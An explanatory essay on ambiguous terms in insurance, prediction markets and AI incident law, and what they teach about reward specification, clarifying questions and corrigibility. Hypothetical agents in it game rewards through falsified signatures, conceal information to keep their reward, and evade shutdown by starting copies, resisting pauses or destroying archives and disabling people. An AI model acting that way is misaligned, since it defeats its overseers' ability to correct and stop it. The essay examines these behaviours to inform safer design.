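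Some of the losing insurers did define the disputed word, but their definition relied on the word "event", which their forms left undefined. Judge Walker, quoted by Mondaq, said "event" could mean either all related phenomena, such as the coordinated attacks, or one physical phenomenon, such as a single crash.

Whether a policyholder benefits from counting one occurrence or two depends on the size of the losses. Suppose a policy has a deductible of $1 million and a limit of $10 million for each occurrence. If two fires cause $3 million of damage each, the policyholder collects $5 million for one occurrence and $4 million for two. If they cause $9 million each, the policyholder collects $10 million for one and $16 million for two. Silverstein's broker had written a broad definition of "occurrence" to save its clients from paying several deductibles, but the definition later favoured the insurers.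 Cozen O'Connor's *Insurance Coverage Observer* (2007) notes that Silverstein's lawyers questioned a Travelers witness about a case in which the company had taken the opposite approach, treating arson fires in four buildings as separate occurrences.

The court could apply the WilProp definition without a trial about what "occurrence" meant, but it took a trial to establish which insurers had agreed to that definition. Before the attack, the broker had sent Travelers a list of more than 76 differences between their two forms, but the list didn't mention that Travelers' form lacked a definition of "occurrence". Seven insurers settled for $2 billion in May 2007, almost six years after the attack. Claims Journal (2007) puts the two sides' legal and court costs at hundreds of millions of dollars. A hospital that revises its definition of a delivery should likewise record which version applies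 to each shift.

Insurers often avoid arguments about causes by grouping losses by when they happened. According to Bagli's report, insurers treated four Florida hurricanes as four occurrences because more than 72 hours separated each from the next. Allianz also had a 72-hour clause, but it covered named perils, and the appeals court refused to decide the World Trade Center case on the basis of that clause.

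Murray argues in *The Law of Describing Accidents* (2009) that counting causes gives inconsistent results in very similar cases. He proposes asking instead whether the losses were statistically independent, since insurers' calculations assume that one customer's loss doesn't make another's more likely. The two crashes look like one occurrence on this test, because a single plan made both likely. The test suits insurance because it is based on why insurers need to count occurrences.

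### Dating an asbestos injury

Asbestos can damage a worker's lungs for decades before doctors diagnose a disease. A manufacturer's liability insurance usually covers injuries that happen during a stated period, so courts had to decide when an asbestos injury happens.

In *Insurance Company of North America v. Forty-Eight Insulations* (1980), a federal appeals court dated injury from asbestos to the years of exposure. It divided the cost among the insurers for those years and made the manufacturer pay for the years when it had no insurance. In *Eagle-Picher v. Liberty Mutual* (1982), another court dated the injury to when the disease became manifest, which helped a manufacturer that had been uninsured for most of the years it sold asbestos products. In *Keene v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981), the court counted the whole period from first exposure to manifestation and let the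 manufacturer choose which of its policies would pay. Some later courts instead spread the cost over the whole period in proportion to time.

Suppose a worker inhales asbestos from 1961 to 1970, receives a diagnosis in 1985 and wins $100,000 from the asbestos manufacturer. Insurer A covered the manufacturer from 1961 to 1965, it had no insurance from 1966 to 1980, and insurer B covered it from 1981 to 1985.

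| When the injury happens | Insurer A pays | Insurer B pays | Manufacturer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| During exposure, shared by year | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| At manifestation | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Whole period, manufacturer chooses A | $100,000, less any share it recovers from B | Any share A recovers | $0 |
| Whole period, shared by year | $20,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |

Medical evidence can show when asbestos fibres first damage tissue, but not whether slight damage without symptoms is the "injury" that a policy covers. The choice of date also affects behaviour. If injury is dated from when the disease manifests, an insurer that expects a wave of diagnoses can stop selling cover before it arrives, much as a robot could escape a penalty for a patient's death if its episode ended before the patient died. These disputes can last for decades. K&L Gates' *New York Court Rejects Insurer's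 Defenses to Coverage for Asbestos Claims* (2017) describes a ruling on hundreds of claims from the construction of the original World Trade Center.

### A suit, a map and a permanent peace

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Polymarket, one of the largest, lets anybody propose an outcome and anybody else challenge it. Each side puts down a deposit, which the loser forfeits. If the dispute continues, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on the outcome.

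In 2025, a Polymarket contract was to pay out if Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was photographed or filmed "wearing a suit" between 22 May and 30 June. On 24 June he attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, without a tie. Several news outlets called the outfit a suit, which was correct if a suit is any matching jacket and trousers, but a narrower definition requires conventional formal business wear. The contract relied on a consensus of credible reporting, and the token holders ruled in July that the answer was no.

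A contract that November was written to pay out if a map published by the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, showed that Russia had captured a particular place in the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. The map showed a Russian advance around the deadline, so the contract paid out as though the capture had happened. The institute later said that the edit was unauthorized and removed it.

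Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, describes a larger dispute. The contract required a "permanent" peace, and in mid-June 2026 traders still disagreed over whether an interim agreement was enough. "Permanent" might describe what an agreement promises or what a later, final agreement has to establish. It can't sensibly mean that the peace must last forever, because no finite record could confirm that.

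Even when a contract names a source, people can disagree about what the source has to show. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* reports on a contract about bitcoin belonging to Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's unidentified inventor. The contract relies on the labels that Arkham, a data company, gives to digital wallets, so it can be settled without establishing who Nakamoto is. Traders still challenged two proposals to settle it as "yes", and in December 2026 it was awaiting final review.

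### When a reporting clock starts

Laws on reporting AI incidents address timing by setting deadlines. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 counted from when the developer learned of the incident, or learned enough facts to reasonably believe one had occurred. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, her office described the 72-hour deadline as running from when the developer determines that an incident occurred.

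Suppose a model injures somebody on 1 March, an engineer has good reason to suspect this on 5 March, and an investigation confirms it on 25 March.

| Rule | Report due |
|---|---|
| 72 hours from reasonable belief | 8 March |
| 15 days from discovery, if good reason to suspect is enough | 20 March |
| 72 hours from determination | 28 March |
| 15 days from discovery, if discovery requires confirmation | 9 April |

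A 72-hour limit can expire later than a 15-day one if its clock starts later. Starting the clock when a developer determines that an incident occurred also gives the developer a reason to investigate slowly. Starting it when the developer reasonably believes one occurred reduces that incentive. A law that started the clock at the incident itself would penalize developers for failing to report what they couldn't have known.

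SB 53 also depends on how incidents are counted, because it defines a catastrophic risk partly by the possibility of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries "arising from a single incident". If a model contributed to two attacks a day apart that each seriously injured 30 people, the total would pass the threshold only if the attacks counted as one incident. Counting them as one would increase the developer's obligations, whereas a single-event reading halved what some insurers owed Silverstein.

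### The same devices with an optimizing agent

Contracts, markets and laws all name a source that decides what happened, set a cut-off, count related events as one and appoint a final arbiter. The people involved try to get favourable answers, but an agent in training may try far more often. If one in a thousand attempts to corrupt a source succeeds, a million attempts produce about a thousand successes, and training reinforces each of them.

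Suppose the hospital decides that a delivery counts if and only if the ward's medicine record shows it by 17:00. Setting down a tray is then not enough, because only the entry counts. But if the robot can get a busy nurse to sign for three trays when it has brought one, it scores 30 points instead of 10. Even if this works only 30% of the time and each attempt takes away 1 point for effort, the robot gains 0.3 × 20 − 1 = 5 points on average. A source that the robot can't influence, such as a later count of the ward's stock by the pharmacy, would be safer, but the people who know most about a delivery are usually the ones the robot deals with.

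A cut-off makes it easier to get away with falsifying a record, because the false record only has to last until somebody reads it. The hospital could keep the 17:00 delivery deadline but wait until the next morning to decide whether the medicine arrived by then, which gives nurses time to correct the record. The same delay might have exposed the edit to the Myrnohrad map. Delay won't help if the robot can also alter the evidence people use to make corrections.

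Merging clauses are riskier still. If the hospital borrowed the WilProp wording for injuries, a fault in the robot's braking that hurt 40 patients over a week could count as "one series of similar causes". A penalty of 100 would then come to 2.5 per patient, and after the first injury the robot would have no reason to avoid the rest. Murray's test has a similar flaw here, because all the robot's collisions come from the same program and may not be independent. Insurers can accept merging because a policyholder seldom gains anything from a second disaster, but an agent may complete an extra delivery with each collision.

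Counting several events as one is usually a safeguard when the events earn rewards, as with the rule of one reward per dose. A hospital should therefore give one reward for each thing it needed done and one penalty for each person hurt.

An arbiter can end a dispute that no definition covers, but an agent may learn to bring claims just because some of them succeed. If a successful appeal earns the robot 10 points and an unsuccessful one loses it a deposit of c, appealing pays whenever its chance p of winning satisfies

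p > c / (10 + c)

The robot should appeal every refusal if there is no deposit, but with a deposit of 10 it should appeal only when it is more likely than not to win. Polymarket's deposits deter weak claims in the same way, but they don't stop a claimant who can make a false claim persuasive or influence the voters. Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, reports a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process for deciding outcomes is open to manipulation.

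In court, each side has an opponent who can challenge its evidence, a protection that a reward function lacks by default. The insurers could afford to contest every piece of Silverstein's evidence, but if the robot presents its case to a nurse at the end of a long shift, nobody argues the other side. The hospital could have a separate system look for evidence against each of the robot's claims, provided that system doesn't benefit when a claim is accepted.

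### Why gaps remain

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explicitly compares AI objectives to contracts. A *complete contingent contract* would specify an agent's reward for every action in every state of the world, but economists have long recognized that such contracts are routinely impossible to write. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in reward functions are likewise "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

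Contracts leave gaps for several reasons. People can't foresee every circumstance, and covering even the foreseeable ones takes effort. Some facts are impossible for a court to verify or for anyone to describe unambiguously. The AI counterpart is a reward that designers can't yet build or an agent can't learn from. Sometimes people leave a gap on purpose because they expect to renegotiate or want a third party to decide later with better information. Several of these explanations fit the World Trade Center insurance binders, since the parties needed cover quickly and expected to agree on the details afterwards.

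A contract can also look complete when it isn't. In one example, a farmer promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably don't intend to require delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten. Defining "deliver" more precisely wouldn't add these exceptions.

People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that earns rewards only for moving boxes across a room and so knocks over a vase in its path. A person with the same terms would walk around the vase, knowing that a court or an employer would treat breaking it as violating an *implied term*. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will have to draw on such outside norms. They want researchers to build systems that can work out what the surrounding institutions would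 require, rather than write a fixed list of norms into the agent, because the right answer varies. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, nobody may care about the vase, unless it is sacred to those patients.

The insurance dispute supports part of this view. The court used the customs of the trade to interpret "occurrence", as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would expect. But industry witnesses described those customs differently, so the customs didn't settle the matter, and an agent that consulted them perfectly would have found the same disagreement.

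The agent may also have reasons to preserve a gap between its reward and what people want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that such a gap can give the agent interests that conflict with people's. An advanced agent that expects people to rewrite its reward might withhold information to preserve the old one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that frequent requests for human guidance aren't enough reason to trust an agent, because it could ask about harmless cases and stay silent about the ones where it expects people to object. For example, the robot could ask daily whether a tray left on a chair counts as delivered and never mention that it collects signatures in advance.

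One lesson from economics is to pay less for what is easy to measure. A repair shop can count repairs more easily than it can check diagnoses, so paying mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to tell customers that sound cars need work. The hospital might similarly reduce its reward for each delivery if it can't yet reliably reward care around patients. The robot would then lose less by slowing down and gain less from a false signature. It would still meet cases that nobody had ruled on, often with only seconds to decide.

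## Choosing an action when several readings are allowed

Suppose the hospital robot brings a medicine to a ward and finds no nurse at the door. Its objective adds 10 points for each delivery, and "delivered" may mean left at the ward door or placed in a nurse's hand. The robot can leave the medicine at the door. It can wait and hand the medicine to a nurse, which counts as a delivery on both readings but takes time worth 4 points of other work. Or it can call the ward manager to ask which reading applies, which takes time worth 1 point, and then take the best action under that reading.

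### Leave, wait or ask

An objective like this one amounts to a set of reward functions, one for each admissible reading:

R = {r₁, r₂, …, rₙ}

Let Vᵢ(a) be the return that the robot can expect from action a under rᵢ. The robot could follow any of these rules:

- Do only what is best under every reading, so that Vᵢ(a) ≥ Vᵢ(b) for every reading i and every alternative b.
- Give each reading a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and maximize the average Σᵢ wᵢVᵢ(a).
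- Guard against the worst reading by maximizing the smallest Vᵢ(a).
- Ask somebody to choose a reading, and maximize the one reward function that remains.

Asking also takes time, so it has its own row in the table.

| Action | Door reading | Hand reading | Average, equal weights | Worst case | Largest shortfall from the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the medicine | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
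| Wait for a nurse | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Ask first | 9 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 1 |

No action is best under both readings, so the first rule doesn't select one. The robot can't avoid choosing, because standing still at the door counts as waiting. Giving the readings equal weight favours asking, while the worst-case rule favours waiting.

Choosing the action with the highest average value doesn't require exact weights. If the door reading has weight w, the average value is 10w for leaving, 6 for waiting and 5 + 4w for asking, so asking is best whenever w is between 1/4 and 5/6.

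The worst-case rule does badly when one answer can serve for many deliveries. Over 100 deliveries like this one, asking once returns 999 or 599 points, depending on the reading, while always waiting returns 600 on either. Under this rule, the robot still waits, giving up 399 points on one reading to gain one point on the other. *Minimax regret*, the rule of minimizing the largest shortfall, favours asking in both the one-delivery and the 100-delivery case. The worst-case rule makes more sense when one reading includes a severe harm that later shifts can't make up for.

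### Weights when no fact is missing

If the hospital's manual defines "delivered" and the robot hasn't seen it, w can be an ordinary probability that the manual contains the door reading. If nobody has ever decided what "delivered" means, w has to be something else. Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, gives the example of someone who may have promised at a party to vote for Mary. If he has forgotten what he said, he can look for witnesses, but if he remembers every word and the words were ambiguous, gathering evidence seems out of place.

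Without evidence to correct them, the weights depend on how somebody lists the readings. Suppose the hospital notices that "in a nurse's hand" covers four finer readings, which differ over whether the nurse must be on duty and must work on that ward. If each action scores the same under all four in this case, equal weights over the five readings give the door reading a weight of 0.2. Asking then averages 5.8 and waiting still averages 6, so the robot now waits instead of asking, although nothing about the delivery has changed. An ordinary probability can start out wrong in the same way, but observation can correct it.

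The philosopher Ruth Chang noticed another difference, which Williams discusses. Someone torn between giving to an arts charity and a homeless charity will usually still be torn if one gift grows by a penny. If they were facing ordinary uncertainty and the two options had exactly equal expected value, the extra penny would make one option better. The robot's weights behave like probabilities in this respect. With w = 0.6, leaving and waiting are both worth 6, so a bonus of 0.01 for leaving makes it the better option.

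Some theories of vagueness give the weights a meaning. If "delivered" has a hidden boundary, w is a probability about where that boundary lies. If truth comes in degrees, w can be the degree to which leaving the medicine is delivering it. Williams illustrates the second idea with a bower bird that values blue objects and can add either one clearly blue object or two borderline ones. The clearly blue object adds 1. Two objects that are each blue to degree 0.6 add 1.2, so the bird should choose them, but if each is blue to degree 0.4, they add only 0.8 and it should choose the clearly blue one. A bird that counts an object only if it is *true* that the object is blue should choose the clearly blue object in both cases, if borderline claims are not true.

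A hospital could follow that last rule by rewarding only what counts as a delivery on every admissible reading. Leaving the medicine would then earn a reward of 0. This makes the objective precise in this case, but it does so by adopting the stricter reading. People may still disagree about which readings are admissible.

### A rule against compromise

Williams (2014) rejects averaging in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*. His main example is Peter van Inwagen's Cabinet, a machine that disrupts people so severely that it is indeterminate whether they survive. Alpha is about to enter, and somebody called Omega will come out. A broker offers to pay Omega thousands of dollars if Alpha invests $100 now. Alpha cares only about what happens to Alpha, and would otherwise spend the $100 on a party.

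| Alpha's choice | Omega is Alpha | Omega is somebody else |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

If Alpha had an ordinary 50% chance of survival, investing would have an expected value of 0 and rejecting −40, so Alpha should invest. In the Cabinet, Alpha has no such probability to use. Williams explores a rule that Brian Weatherson named *Caprice*, which permits any action that is best on at least one reading. Under a second rule, *Randomize*, Alpha chooses each of these actions with a probability equal to the share of readings on which it is best. Williams aims to show how such behaviour could be rational, but only sketches why anyone should want to behave this way.

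These rules forbid hedging. Suppose it is indeterminate whether a patient is alive, and the best option is an expensive treatment if she is alive and withholding treatment if she isn't. Caprice forbids a cheap, mediocre treatment because it isn't the best option on either reading, even though it might be a sensible compromise under ordinary uncertainty.

In the robot's case, Caprice permits leaving and waiting but forbids asking. Under each reading taken alone, there is no doubt for an answer to resolve, so asking only loses a point. Asking is forbidden even when one question would serve for 100 deliveries. If asking took no time, it would be permitted, because it would score 10 or 6 and be best on both readings. This is a poor result for an assistant, though Williams wasn't discussing clarifying questions.

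Caprice also needs a way to keep successive choices consistent. Suppose Alpha invests and the broker then offers to refund half the money if Alpha cancels the deal. Accepting the refund is best on the reading where Omega is somebody else, so Caprice seems to permit it. But Alpha then ends up with +5 or −95, which is worse on both readings than rejecting the first offer. Williams's solution is to discard, after each action, every reading that would have forbidden it. Under this rule, a robot that leaves a medicine because the door reading recommends it can't come back a minute later to wait for a nurse.

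Adam Elga raised a harder problem. The broker offers Alpha a few dollars to postpone the decision for five minutes. Alpha expects to choose at random later, so postponing is worth +56 on one reading and −94 on the other. On both readings, postponing is worse than acting now, although Alpha would gain money and lose no options. One of Williams's replies is to evaluate whole plans, because "postpone, then invest" and "postpone, then reject" are each best on one reading. Another is *mind-making*, in which an agent who is forced to act makes a real judgement about the indeterminate question and keeps to it. Postponing can then be evaluated on each reading by assuming that Alpha will later choose as that reading requires. Neither reply permits tossing a coin, even if the coin gives the same chances as choosing at random.

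Bales (2017), in *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, shows that Williams's rule also permits too much. Suppose the robot could wait for a nurse down the corridor, which is worth 6 on the hand reading but 0 on the door reading. On the hand reading, this ties with waiting at the door, so the rule permits it even though waiting at the door is better on the door reading. Bales argues that nobody should choose an option when another is at least as good on every reading and better on some.

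This requirement doesn't settle whether the robot may ask. Bales discusses a puzzle with the same structure, in which one option is second best on both readings, and offers two principles. *Modest* forbids that option because no reading permits it. *Cardinal Hedging* adds up each option's values across the readings and picks the option with the highest total. For the robot, asking scores 14, waiting 12 and leaving 10, so it picks asking.

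Bales also considers a looser principle, which permits every option that passes the first requirement. Suppose Bertha can have either $100 before entering the Cabinet, or $50.01 before entering and another $50.01 for whoever comes out. Splitting the money gains her two cents if she survives and loses her $49.99 if she doesn't. The looser principle permits this bad bargain because it ignores the sizes of gains and losses.

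Bales leaves the choice between Modest and Cardinal Hedging to the reader. Cardinal Hedging suits the robot better, because losing one point on each reading is a small sacrifice to avoid a loss of 4 or 6. But it requires weights again, since even an unweighted sum treats the readings as equally important. Bales allows unequal weights, for example if one reading fits the case better than another. A hospital can use such weights as long as it decides for itself how much each reading should matter and doesn't expect the robot to learn this by watching the ward.

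### What an answer settles

The ward manager's answer reports a fact if the manual already defines "delivered", but it is a ruling if nobody has decided what counts. If the hospital makes the reward depend on the manager's ruling, the two columns of the delivery table describe two possible rulings, and the robot can assign ordinary probabilities to them. The robot is then uncertain about a future event instead of facing an indeterminate one, so Caprice is no longer an obstacle to asking.

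This gives the robot a reason to ask whichever manager is more likely to accept the door reading. If one manager accepts it 90% of the time, asking is worth 8.6 on average. If another accepts it 30% of the time, asking is worth 6.2. The robot gains 2.4 points by calling the first, without improving the delivery. The hospital should name who answers, as contracts name an arbiter, and record each ruling so that the robot can't keep asking until it gets a favorable one.

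### The stated reward as evidence

Some AI researchers already treat the reward that a designer writes down as uncertain. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, take it to be an observation about what the designer wants, made with particular training situations in mind. In simplified form, the agent applies Bayes' rule:

P(r* | r̃) ∝ P(r̃ | r*) · P(r*)

Here r̃ is the stated reward and r* the true one. The designer is more likely to have written r̃ if behaviour that does well on r̃ in training also does well on r*. The agent then plans cautiously in new situations where the plausible true rewards differ.

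Suppose the hospital tested its robot only on wards where a nurse always stood at the door. Rewarding deliveries would have worked equally well under either reading, so the stated reward doesn't favor either one. Now suppose some tests took place on unstaffed wards, and the designer would have been four times as likely to write this reward if the door reading was right. Equal starting weights then become 0.8 for the door reading and 0.2 for the other. Leaving is now worth 8, waiting 6 and asking 8.2. A planner that considers only the worst case would still wait.

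*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which has the agent question the designer, explicitly assumes that there is a true reward "which the designer knows implicitly". A hospital that never thought about unstaffed doors may have no such knowledge. Its answer to the robot's question can then create the preference that the robot assumes it is discovering, and Bayes' rule will still produce confident probabilities.

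*Assistance games* make a similar assumption. In the version in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a user and an agent share the reward

R = G(s, θ) − C

where θ is the user's hidden intent, G is the value of the final state s given that intent, and C covers the burden of reading questions, answering them and receiving the wrong help. The delivery table is a small game of this kind, with two possible intents and a C of 1 for a question. The solution is to ask when w is between 1/4 and 5/6.

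*AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that assistance games have an advantage over training on human ratings of single responses, because such training discourages questions and hedging. Assistance games also remove the incentive to deceive, because the agent's score depends on the user's true reward and not on feedback. That protection weakens when the user has no settled reward on some point, because an agent that influences the user's answer also influences the standard used to score it.

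There are alternatives to averaging even when the probabilities are sound. *Planning With Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (2019) considers robots with several candidate formulas for one task, written in linear temporal logic. Suppose a robot is delivering medicine, and the candidate formulas require that the medicine reach the door (probability 0.4), that a nurse receive it (0.35), and that a nurse receive it and sign (0.25). The robot can leave the medicine at the door or get a signature at a distant nurses' station.

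| Rule | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Satisfy the most likely formula | Leaves it at the door |
| Satisfy as many formulas as possible | Goes to the nurses' station |
| Maximize average satisfaction | Goes to the nurses' station (0.6 against 0.4) |
| Satisfy the likeliest formulas until their total probability passes 0.7 | Neither, because it must satisfy the first two together |

Counting the satisfied formulas suits a designer who wants all of them satisfied as far as possible. If a robot has inferred the formulas from demonstrations, one of them is presumably right, so averaging over them is suitable.

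### Whether language models ask

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that language models could identify ambiguous questions but rarely asked for clarification when they had to answer them. When given retrieved documents, the models answered more accurately but were less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes earlier tests in which ten models asked too seldom, especially late in long conversations, and agents tended to make up missing details needed for a tool call.

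In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models followed instructions for placing pieces. All three models examined asked more questions when they were less certain, as measured by the spread of their stated beliefs, and nearly all the questions named the confusing piece. But this measure was too weak to trigger questions reliably, so a robot that relied on it could fail to ask when asking would help.

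Instructing a model to ask clarifying questions doesn't solve this. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked vague questions that didn't recover the missing information. The paper's training method rewards a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, and separately rewards the decision to ask or answer.

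Training can make a model fairly accurate at deciding whether to ask for clarification. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in about 84% of all cases, including clear ones. The second figure matters because a model that always asks would score 100% on the first. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask relevant questions that users could answer matched GPT-5's performance on software tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

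*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarification would raise agents' success by about 15 percentage points on tasks with underspecified goals. The gain was 17.4 points greater when information about the goal was missing than when it was ambiguous.

These methods mostly assume that somebody already has the answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), for example, values a question by how far the reply moves the model towards the "ground-truth goal". That works when a user forgot to mention a date, but it provides no way to score a question about unstaffed doors if the hospital has no view until the robot asks.

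An agent can also choose a reading and say which one it chose. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses into those that ask, those that state an assumption and proceed, and those that show no sign of noticing a gap. The robot could leave the medicine and send the message "left at the door, recorded as delivered". This resembles Williams's mind-making, except that a nurse can overrule the robot's judgement. It is faster than waiting for a reply, but unsuitable for actions that nobody can undo.

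### When the event is the agent's own shutdown

Asking a question can be the wrong response when people are trying to switch the agent off. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite default incentives to resist. They look for an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the button press, and passes this behaviour on to any new systems it creates. None of the proposals they examined met every requirement.

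Suppose an agent receives 10 points for shutting down after the button is pressed, and a copy of it could earn 3 more by continuing to work. "Shut down" may mean that the original process stops or that no copy is running. As before, the agent loses 1 point if it asks which meaning is intended.

| Action | Original process stops | No copy is running | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop without making a copy | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
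| Start a copy, then stop | 13 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Ask, then follow the answer | 12 | 9 | 10.5 | 9 |

Equal weights and minimax regret both favour asking, and Caprice permits starting the copy. Only the worst-case rule gives the result that the person at the button presumably wants. While the agent asks, it keeps running and can argue for the looser reading. A designer should make the agent first stop under every reading whose effects people can later reverse, then let them decide whether to delete the stored copy.

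Elliott Thornley has studied why agents might resist the shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists six of Thornley's assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it cares about the results of its actions but not about whether anyone has tampered with the button. An agent that meets these conditions acts on its preferences between results, so it will tend to prevent its shutdown if it expects to do more good by staying on.

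Thornley's proposed remedy is an agent that has preferences only between *trajectories* (complete possible histories) with the same time until shutdown. If shutdown comes later in one trajectory than in the other, the agent prefers neither, and a small improvement to one of them doesn't change this, much as an extra penny doesn't settle Chang's choice between charities. This is meant to keep the agent from giving anything up to hasten or delay its shutdown.

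The proposal needs a definite moment of shutdown. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes a button that makes an AI "safely cease action and suspend itself to disk", but people can restart a suspended system, so suspension may not count as shutdown.

| History | Time until it first stops | Time until it last stops | Steps spent running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops for good at step 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
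| Pauses at step 10, restarts at step 40, stops at step 60 | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Runs without a break until step 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If the first stop counts as shutdown, the top two histories have equal length. The agent may prefer the one with a restart and try to persuade people to archive the agent instead of deleting it. If the last stop counts as shutdown, the bottom two have equal length, and the agent may resist the pause because it could do twice as much work without one. If only the steps spent running count, all three lengths differ. But an unbroken run of 30 steps then has the same length as the history with the pause, and an agent that discounts later rewards may prefer to avoid the pause.

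The strict rule gave no instruction for the delivery, but it is useful here. A designer could let the agent prefer one history to another only if the two have equal length on *every* admissible reading. The agent would then have no preference among the three histories in the table, but it could still prefer better work to worse when comparing unbroken runs of equal length. However, it would have fewer preferences to guide its work, and the designer would have to list the readings in advance, including those on which a copy on another machine counts as the same agent.

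The choice of reading matters just as much when shutdown is the goal. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) defend giving an AI the goal of shutting itself down. If such a system learned to escape human control, it would shut itself down instead of harming people, and the shutdown would warn its developers. Soares and colleagues had objected that the system might manipulate people into switching it off, but Goldstein and Robinson consider this problem less serious. If "shutdown" means a single stop, the system can achieve its goal by pausing. But if it means that no copy ever runs again, the system has a reason to destroy its archives, and perhaps to disable anyone who could restart it, before shutting down.
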